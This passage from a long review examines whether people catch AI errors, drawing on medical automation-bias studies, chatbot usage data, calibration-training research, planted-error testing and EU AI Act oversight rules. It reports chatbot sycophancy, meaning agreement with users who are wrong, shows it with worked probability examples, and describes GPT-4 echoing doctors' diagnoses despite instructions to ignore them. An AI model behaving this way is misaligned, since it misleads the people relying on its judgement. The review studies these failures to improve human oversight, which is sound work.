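The results also depend on whether researchers planted the AI's errors. AI systems tend to make their own mistakes on cases that doctors find hard too. Working alone, the dermatologists were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right but only 52% of those where it was wrong. In the lung study, pathologists working alone were right in at most 33% of the observations where the AI was wrong, compared with 83% overall. Researchers who plant an error can put it in a case that most doctors would otherwise get right, so the wrong advice could change more right answers. But a planted error in an easy case should also be easier to notice, which makes the results from the mammography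 experiment and the trial of trained doctors more worrying.

How easily a doctor can check the advice probably also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Counting every tumour cell in an image would take too long in routine work, so pathologists usually estimate by eye and have no quick way to show that the AI's figure is wrong. But having the means to check was evidently not enough for all of the trained doctors in Pakistan, who had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could use other references, yet still did worse with wrong advice.

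The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of checking. For example, the dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. Clinicians tend to defer more when they see the AI's suggestion first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Showing doctors an AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily make its answers easier to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a language model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The doctors tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

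Seeing how an AI reached its answer can also increase trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared a model's answers to 315 cases with and without tools such as literature search. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases and sometimes ranked its wrong answers highest. However, they had to rank answers from three systems, so a wrong answer could come first just because the others seemed worse. Ranking an answer first is also weaker evidence of reliance than giving up a correct diagnosis, which some of the dermatologists did.

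## Whether practice and training with AI make people check more

The trial of doctors in Pakistan could not show whether their AI course made them better at catching errors, because every participant had taken it. Other evidence comes from records of chatbot use, surveys, and experiments in which people learn to prompt. Most of it measures whether people try to check the AI's output, which is easier to observe than whether they find the errors.

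### How often users question a chatbot

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) provides the largest set of figures on visible checking. It covers 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in January. A language model screened each conversation for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use. Users refined their requests in 85.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%.

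The next table compares conversations in which users did and did not refine their requests, and conversations in which Claude did and did not produce an artefact, meaning a finished item such as a document, piece of code or interactive tool.

| What users did | No refining | Refining | No artefact | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | 30.9% | 54.5% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Specified a format | 16.1% | 32.4% | 28.3% | 42.8% |
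| Refined their requests | – | – | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Pointed out missing context | 5.7% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 15.8% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 3.2% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Checked facts | – | – | 9.2% | 5.5% |

Users who refined their requests were 5.6 times as likely as other users to question Claude's reasoning. At face value, this counts against the idea that getting useful answers from an AI and checking them are separate skills.

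But a longer conversation gives people more chances to question something. Suppose that every follow-up message has the same 3.2% chance of questioning the reasoning. A conversation with one follow-up would then include a question 3.2% of the time, and a conversation with six would include one 17.7% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.032)⁶ ≈ 0.177.

That is almost exactly the gap in the table, even though everyone in this example is equally critical. Questioning an answer is also one way of refining it, so the two measures partly overlap. About 82% of the conversations in which users refined their requests contained no questioning.

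The figures for artefacts fit the overconfidence claim better. When Claude produced finished work, users gave more instructions and refined the work more, but they did less visible checking. They questioned the reasoning less and checked facts roughly 40% less often.

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also gives two less worrying explanations. Some artefacts, such as the design of a web page, may depend less on facts, and users may test an artefact outside the conversation, for example by running the code. The index compares conversations rather than following people over time, so it can't show whether anyone became less critical with practice.

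### Checks that happen outside the chat

A later set of interviews suggests that a lot of checking happens elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on 129 people who had signed up for its AI courses and agreed to talk to a Claude-based interviewer. Of those who answered the survey questions, about two-thirds used AI every day, and about two-thirds had used it for at least six months.

When describing recent work, 51% of the interviewees said they had checked Claude's output against something external, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI. This figure isn't comparable with the 8.7% of conversations in the index. The interviewees were unusually motivated, and each described work they remembered, whereas the index covers all kinds of conversations, including ones where little depended on the answer.

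Sixty-two of the interviewees named something that made checking difficult. The most common problem was lack of subject knowledge, although Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. Some people without a technical background, for example, had followed Claude through software projects without being able to tell good code from bad. These were experienced users who knew they ought to check, so their difficulty is evidence that skill with AI doesn't replace domain knowledge.

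Their self-ratings show a similar pattern. They were most confident about knowing when to verify (3.9 on a five-point scale), less confident about judging whether an answer was correct (3.7), and least confident about judging whether it was complete (3.5). The differences are small, and nobody tested whether the ratings were accurate.

People also described 18 occasions when they had missed an error, and half of those who described one said it had changed how they worked. Some began to require Claude to quote its source before giving a recommendation. This supports the idea that people learn to verify from the errors they discover, but these accounts don't cover errors they never discovered.

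### Higher stakes and longer experience

People seem to look more closely at AI output when more depends on it. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Stanford University researchers analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic. They sorted tasks into four levels, from private and easily reversed to irreversible or potentially very harmful. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of conversations in which users accepted Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%, and the average conversation length rose from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

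These figures are evidence that users don't simply accept whatever they get. But someone can rewrite a contract in a friendlier tone without checking whether it is legally sound. Shao and colleagues did not know which outputs contained errors, so they could not measure how many errors users caught.

The labels may also be unreliable. A language model assigned them, and at first it agreed with the researchers on only 56% of a small set of test conversations. The researchers rewrote its instructions until it agreed with them on all of these conversations. But they used the same conversations to improve the instructions and to test them, so the final score is weak evidence of how well the model labeled the rest.

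Experience with AI is more relevant to the overconfidence claim than the stakes are. In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users refined their work more and were less likely to hand over a whole task. Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or four points after adjusting for task, model, country and other differences.

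This is some of the best evidence that elicitation skill grows with use, although people who get poor results may stop using Claude, leaving more successful people among the longer-term users. It isn't evidence about verification, because Claude itself judged from the conversation whether it had succeeded. A conversation could still count as a success if Claude made a mistake that neither it nor the user noticed.

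Experience also changes how people supervise agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

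Experienced users may therefore be replacing routine approvals with closer attention at important moments. That would be sensible if they interrupt when something is going wrong. But they may instead interrupt because they changed their minds, or because they give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Approving each action is not necessarily safer. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

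### Believing that AI makes mistakes and finding one

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, those who were very familiar with generative AI were 2.64 times as likely as unfamiliar people to say it makes mistakes often or very often. Researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute reported the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026).

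The figure of 2.64 is an odds ratio, so very familiar people were less than 2.64 times as likely as unfamiliar people to say that AI often errs. If 20% of unfamiliar people had said so, for example, about 40% of very familiar people would have. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.55 to 4.48. How people used AI, at work or in private, made no clear difference to this belief once the researchers accounted for familiarity and attitudes.

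The very familiar group also had 2.34 times the odds of having high trust in AI's results (95% interval 1.04 to 5.24). A person can trust AI's results and still think it often fails if they believe that it fails on other people's questions but not on their own, or that they would notice when it failed. The belief that they would notice would be overconfident if it were wrong, but the survey did not test it.

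Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether they checked AI's results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources. These answers are self-reported, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

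Experience with AI led some respondents to check more and others to check less. Some checked everything because they had seen the AI invent references or make obvious mistakes. Others checked at first but stopped after finding the results reliable. Both reactions are reasonable given what each person saw, but someone who stops checking stops collecting evidence about whether the AI is still reliable.

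About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an error is hard to spot, because nothing prompts the person to check. Believing that AI sometimes makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, since the person still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

Trying to check an AI's work doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The programmers who worked with a coding agent nearly always went beyond the automated checks, but they still failed to fix most of the silent defects. A survey asking them whether they checked the agent's work would have made their oversight look much better than it was.

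How much people check may depend on whether they are confident in the AI or in themselves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Some said they checked the AI's output against the sources it cited or independent ones, but that lack of time limited how much they could do.

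These results suggest that people will scrutinise AI's work less if practice mainly raises their confidence in the tool, and may scrutinise it more if practice mainly makes them feel more able to do the task themselves. The survey can't show that confidence causes either change, and it relied on workers' own accounts of how hard they had thought. Workers who feel able to do the task may also be overconfident, in which case their extra scrutiny might not catch many errors.

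### Teaching people to prompt more critically

One reason to teach prompting is that chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training could reduce it. They asked 60 people with little chatbot experience (average age 50) to rank items by importance in four survival scenarios.

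In each scenario, people first made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a video on AI literacy that warned about sycophancy. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two lessons. The control group learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned five strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

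The chatbot tended to repeat people's mistakes. People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' choices, and people who started with more of these wrong items got advice that contained more of them. When the advice repeated more of a person's errors, their final ranking was less accurate.

The special training reduced the most direct kind of copying, in which the chatbot put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. The odds of this were about 74% lower than in the control group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the training did not reliably reduce how often wrong items appeared somewhere in the advice. For instance, if a user had wrongly ranked a map second, the chatbot might now put it fifth instead of leaving it out. People's final rankings did not become more accurate either.

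Even the improvement in copying may be smaller than it looks. The group with special training started out worse than the control group on a related measure, how closely the chatbot followed the user's order for wrong items, so some of the group's later improvement could be a return to normal after an unusually bad start. Because the control group also heard about sycophancy, the experiment tested the extra lesson rather than AI literacy teaching as a whole.

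The training was meant to change what people got from the chatbot, so it taught prompting as much as checking. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure people's confidence or how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed. But they did show that a prompting lesson can change an AI's answers without improving the user's decision.

A study of home energy use gives little sign that AI literacy makes a broad difference. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), 85 people played a homeowner and used GPT-4o to find five changes of habit that would cut a household's energy use. The researchers sorted them into four groups by how they rated their own AI literacy and their own knowledge of energy use in buildings, then compared the groups on 20 measures of their conversations and conclusions.

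The groups differed on only one measure, how well people identified appliances (*p* = 0.037), and there the difference came from AI literacy. But 20 comparisons would produce one such result by chance on average. If the measures were independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

So the result gives little reason to think that AI literacy helped. Jung and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have made people with different levels of expertise perform more alike. This is possible because most people wrote short prompts and left the analysis to the chatbot. But with only about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed real differences. The groups also may not have differed much in actual AI literacy, because self-ratings are a poor guide to tested literacy.

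### Why a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence

Many people check an answer by asking a chatbot whether it agrees. How much they learn from the reply depends on how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

Suppose that a user is 70% likely to be right about a yes-or-no question. The user asks an independent adviser, who is right 80% of the time and doesn't know what the user thinks. If the user is right, the adviser agrees 80% of the time. If the user is wrong, the adviser agrees only 20% of the time. After the adviser agrees, the chance that the user is right is

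(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%.

Now suppose that the user tells a chatbot the answer and asks for its opinion. The chatbot agrees 95% of the time when the user is right and 90% of the time when the user is wrong. After it agrees, the chance that the user is right is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 71%.

The user has learned almost nothing. Someone who treats the chatbot's agreement as if it came from the adviser will be 90% confident and right 71% of the time, which is 19 points of overconfidence. In 1,000 such questions, the two sources would respond as follows:

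| Invented figures | Independent adviser | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is right, of 700 | 560 | 665 |
| Agrees when the user is wrong, of 300 | 60 | 270 |
| Objects when the user is wrong, of 300 | 240 | 30 |
| Chance the user is right after agreement | 90% | 71% |
| Chance the user is right after an objection | 37% | 54% |

The chatbot's objections are more informative than its agreement, since they lower the chance that the user is right from 70% to 54%. But they are rare, and the user would still do slightly better to ignore them. The adviser's objections lower the chance to 37%, so the user would do better to switch answers.

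The chatbot's agreement is even weaker evidence if the user keeps asking until it agrees. Suppose the user rewords the question whenever the chatbot objects, up to three attempts in all, and each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The chatbot will then agree 99.99% of the time when the user is right and 99.9% of the time when the user is wrong, so its agreement leaves the chance that the user is right at about 70%, where it started. A user who is good at getting the response they want could easily do this without noticing, and feel more confident after each exchange.

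Elicitation skill can also help if people use it to hide their own view from the chatbot. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time when it doesn't know the user's view, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the user's, would be as useful as the adviser. This is why people are advised to leave assumptions out of a prompt. Koyuturk and colleagues' participants had to discuss their own rankings with the chatbot, which may have made this advice hard to follow.

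### What EU law asks of the people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act deals with AI literacy and human oversight separately. Article 4 covers literacy and applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. It originally required them to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to the European Commission's *Article 4*.

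An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the text in *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the amended article, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual, but they must still take account of people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they will use the system.

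According to its preamble, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change because businesses and others had told lawmakers that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden of compliance, especially for smaller firms. A required level would also have been hard to check with self-rated questionnaires.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A person could meet this definition by knowing that AI makes mistakes, even if they couldn't find one in a medical report or code.

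Article 14 comes closer to verification, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In the Act as adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
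- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

The article therefore calls for a system that makes good oversight possible, but it sets no minimum catch rate and does not require testing overseers on output with known errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because everyone in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment had heard about sycophancy and still did not make better decisions with the chatbot after the special training.

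The July amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

Article 14 requires an actual second check in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Both people start from the same suggested match, so the system could mislead them in the same way. Their agreement is most informative if each compares the images before learning the other's decision.

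## Methods for bringing confidence back in line with accuracy

Paying people for accuracy helped only a little in the film experiments. Psychologists have tested more direct ways of correcting confidence, and designers of AI systems have added others.

A method can improve calibration without raising the catch rate, and the reverse is also possible.

### Why lower confidence does not find errors

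The Brier score, a common measure of probability judgements, is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)².

Here *f* is the stated probability that an output is right, and *o* is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is zero.

In this invented example, four people review the same 100 outputs, 80 of which are correct. Each reviewer then rechecks every output they were less than 75% confident in, and we assume that a recheck always finds the error if there is one.

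| Reviewer | Stated chance that the output is right | Overconfidence | Brier score | Errors found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 10 points | 0.170 | 0 |
| B | 80% every time | 0 points | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 95% on 70 outputs (68 right), 50% on 30 (12 right) | 1.5 points | 0.095 | 18 |
| D | 99% on the same 70, 69% on the same 30 | 10 points | 0.117 | 18 |

B has none of A's overconfidence but scores only 0.010 better than A and finds no more errors. Knowing which outputs to doubt lets C score 0.065 better than B and find nearly all the errors. D is as overconfident as A on average but finds as many errors as C.

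The Brier score has three parts, as Stone and Opel (2000) explain in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination.

Variability depends only on the share of correct outputs (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 here), so no reviewer can change it. Discrimination measures how far the share of correct outputs at each confidence level differs from the overall share. It is zero for A and B, who give every output the same rating, and 0.069 for C and D.

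Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination improve together. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. After 100 slides, some students saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of individual advice, which stressed avoiding extreme probabilities. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third group got no training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

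| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard slides | 56.2% → 58.3% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 58.2% → 60.4% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Accuracy, easy slides | 72.6% → 74.6% | 73.9% → 81.1% | 74.8% → 79.4% |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

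Feedback made students less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture made them much better at judging hard slides but did not reduce their overconfidence. On easy slides, their accuracy rose by about 7 points and their confidence by about 14.

A manager who wants reviewers to catch more errors would therefore do better to teach them the subject, even if they end up overconfident. Feedback on calibration is more useful when someone else relies on the reviewer's stated confidence, for instance to decide which work can go out without a second check.

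### Calibration training with feedback

The best-known attempt to train calibration is *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the overconfidence of 12 trained people fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 on questions of moderate difficulty.

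The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. That would make sense if people had mainly learned to report lower confidence, because how much to lower it depends on the task.

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 trained people three months to a year later. They also tested 12 untrained people and eight experts, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more people.

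| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Response to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row divides the change in confidence between hard and easy questions by the change in accuracy, so a value of 1 would mean that confidence changed as much as accuracy did. Trained people were less overconfident than untrained people, but their confidence did not track difficulty any better. The experts responded more to difficulty but overcorrected, and all eight were underconfident.

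Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky. The new test was about as hard as the training questions, so the lower confidence ratings they had learned to give happened to match their accuracy.

Feedback about discrimination, or how well people's probabilities separate one outcome from the other, doesn't seem to solve the problem. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecasting football results received this feedback, but their forecasts did not improve on any measure. People can learn from a low score that they doubt the wrong forecasts, but not which ones they should have doubted.

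Professionals show the same limits. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course. The course included repeated tests with feedback and taught two techniques for checking one's confidence:

- **The equivalent bet.** A reviewer who is 90% sure that a report is correct imagines choosing between $1,000 if it is correct and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. Preferring the wheel means that 90% is too high.
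- **The premortem.** The reviewer assumes that the judgement is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it.

The analysts estimated city populations, giving ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. They also judged true-or-false statements comparing two cities. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which looks like near-perfect calibration.

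However, the average combines two opposite errors that cancel out. The course reduced the analysts' overconfidence about their ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false statements. Kelly and Mandel's figures imply that after the course the analysts were still more than 10 points off on each task, in opposite directions. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

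Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence generally and did not make them better at monitoring it. The study had no untrained group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. But practice alone would not easily explain why confidence fell even where it was already too low.

The difficulty of the task changes for people who review AI output when a developer replaces the model. A reviewer who learned to report 60% confidence in an agent that was right 60% of the time would be 35 percentage points underconfident if they still reported 60% for a new model that was right 95% of the time.

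### Writing down reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten general-knowledge questions in the usual way. They then answered ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each of the two possible answers.

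Without any feedback, people's overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, and their Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. Their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but chance could explain either of these last two changes.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone first answered questions normally. On later questions, they chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each.

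| Reasons written | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) | Calibration error before | Calibration error with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against | 7.4 | 5.2 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Only writing a reason against one's answer produced a statistically reliable reduction in calibration error. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people were already thinking of one. The researchers excluded 11 people who were asked to argue against their answers but wrote mostly supporting reasons, which suggests that the task is harder than it sounds.

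In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each reason for and against their chosen answer. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it, but had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the strength of the first reason against it. Writing down objections lowered confidence overall, but people didn't lower it most where the objections were strongest.

Asking a chatbot to justify its answer is unlikely to improve a reviewer's calibration, because it is like writing another supporting reason. Asking what would make the answer wrong is closer to the method that helped. In code review, that could mean looking for an input that would make the code fail, which many of the programmers who thought aloud for Kaufman and colleagues did.

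There is more evidence that the method improves calibration than that it helps people catch errors. Kelly and Mandel also note that related techniques, such as asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have received little support. If a chatbot supplies the objections, they may not be useful. Koyuturk and colleagues taught people to ask for criticism, but the participants' decisions did not improve.

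### Knowing when to let the AI decide

Another approach is to correct people's confidence in their own ability before they decide whether to follow an AI. Koch describes two older studies that support it. In a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, those who overestimated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In 2024, Ma and colleagues found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally and performed better together with it.

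Better joint results don't necessarily mean better oversight. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 85%, and the AI is right 75% of the time. The user keeps their own answer whenever the two disagree. If accurate feedback corrects the user's belief to 60%, and the user can't tell which questions they are good at, they should follow the AI every time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the user no longer catches any of the AI's errors. To catch errors as well, the user needs to know which questions to trust themselves on.

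Explanations may help people learn this if they show where the AI's reasoning differs from the user's. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which human experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. The researchers paid the experts according to their results and varied whether the experts first saw explanations of how the AI made its predictions.

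People who saw the explanations had confidence that better matched their performance, and by some measures it also varied more with how well they did on each task. They delegated more often and were better at choosing which predictions to delegate. But this happened only when the explanations revealed that the AI's logic differed from their own, and because their confidence fell. The explanations could also make people less confident when they were performing well.

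An explanation of this kind lets people compare the AI's reasoning with their own. For example, an estate agent who values houses mainly by size might learn that an AI gives more weight to distance from a station. The agent would then have reason to doubt valuations of large, remote houses in particular. The explanations that Irons and colleagues tested mostly defended the AI's answer, and people who read them caught fewer errors.

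Von Zahn and colleagues measured whether people knew when to hand over a decision, which is a different skill from noticing the AI's mistakes. Evidence from medicine on noticing mistakes is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

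### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has an independent judgement to compare with it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if doctors give their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Seventy doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. It gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both.

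One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first worked alone with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. Their initial answers served as the baseline for doctors without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
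| AI alone | 87% |

The overall scores of the two groups that used AI did not differ reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. The trial therefore provides no evidence that deciding first improves diagnosis when the AI is usually right.

The study by Everett and colleagues doesn't show whether deciding before consulting the AI helps doctors catch its mistakes, because it did not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Among doctors who decided first, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they still gave up the right answer about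 a third of the time.

The trial also revealed a weakness in the method. The AI's second opinion was not independent, because the doctors had pasted in their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own diagnoses, but the instruction did not always work.

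A doctor could keep the AI's answer from being influenced by their own by recording theirs where the AI can't see it, giving the AI only the case, and then comparing the two.

Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. Their scores rose too, so some of that confidence was justified. But the survey did not cover individual diagnoses.

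### Telling users where the AI is strong and weak

If an AI is less reliable on some kinds of cases, telling users which ones could help them decide what to check more carefully. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 members of the public. Participants read facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Those who had an AI saw its predictions, which were wrong for eight of the 40 people in the main task.

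| Information from the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Copying the AI every time would have scored 80%. People who knew only its overall accuracy did no better than that, because they couldn't tell from a single figure which predictions to doubt. People who saw information about each prediction did slightly better, by about one answer in 40.

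The researchers chose the AI's errors so that half came with a useful warning (low confidence or low accuracy for similar people) and half came with misleading reassurance. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw this information were less likely to follow the errors that came with a warning and more likely to follow those that came with reassurance.

The method depends on how well developers know the AI's weaknesses. Behzad and colleagues trained a simple model to predict when the main model would be wrong, but even after tuning, its predictions were right only 66% of the time. The main model was a conventional statistical program that sorted people into two groups. Someone reviewing a long report from a language model would need to know which sentence or figure to doubt, which a single confidence score for the whole report would not show.

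### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's accuracy and confidence directly by planting errors. A manager could mix outputs with known mistakes, and others known to be correct, into the reviewer's ordinary work and ask for a confidence rating on each verdict. The verdicts would show what share of the mistakes the reviewer catches and what share of the correct outputs they accept. Comparing the ratings with those results would show whether the reviewer's confidence matches their accuracy (calibration) and whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong (sensitivity).

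*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a detailed version of this approach for chemistry students learning to appraise AI. The method starts with a verified set of laboratory results and changes exactly one fact to make a faulty copy. The verified set shows whether an evaluator also finds fault with correct results.

Lavinda tried the procedure on the free version of ChatGPT, not on human reviewers. When asked neutrally to assess the results, ChatGPT detected three of five planted errors. It found the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct results. In one case, it identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake.

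The trial had six conversations, so it is only a demonstration, but two of its lessons probably apply to people. Planted errors should appear without warning during normal work, because a hint that something is wrong changes how closely an evaluator looks. Managers should score finding an error separately from fixing it, since some of the programmers who worked with a coding agent also recognised a defect without repairing it.

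Planted errors could also give reviewers feedback, which they rarely get. Without them, someone who reviews 20 outputs a day might learn of one hidden error every five weeks. Planting one error each working day would give them 25 in that time, and they would find out whether they were right as soon as they submitted each verdict. In the agent experiment, programmers caught more defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although that experiment had no comparison group.

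Assessing one person fairly takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, it still runs from about 40% to 60%. Pooling results across a team gives a useful team-wide estimate sooner, but it doesn't show which reviewer is best.

The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones. If a manager plants only wrong dates, reviewers will learn to check dates, and their scores will rise while other errors get through. It would be better to plant errors that the AI actually made and somebody later found, though these leave out the kinds nobody has noticed yet.

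### Time costs and tests on skilled users

| Method | People tested | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration training | Members of the public and intelligence analysts | 200 questions for the first session of the 1980 training; three to four hours for the analysts' course |
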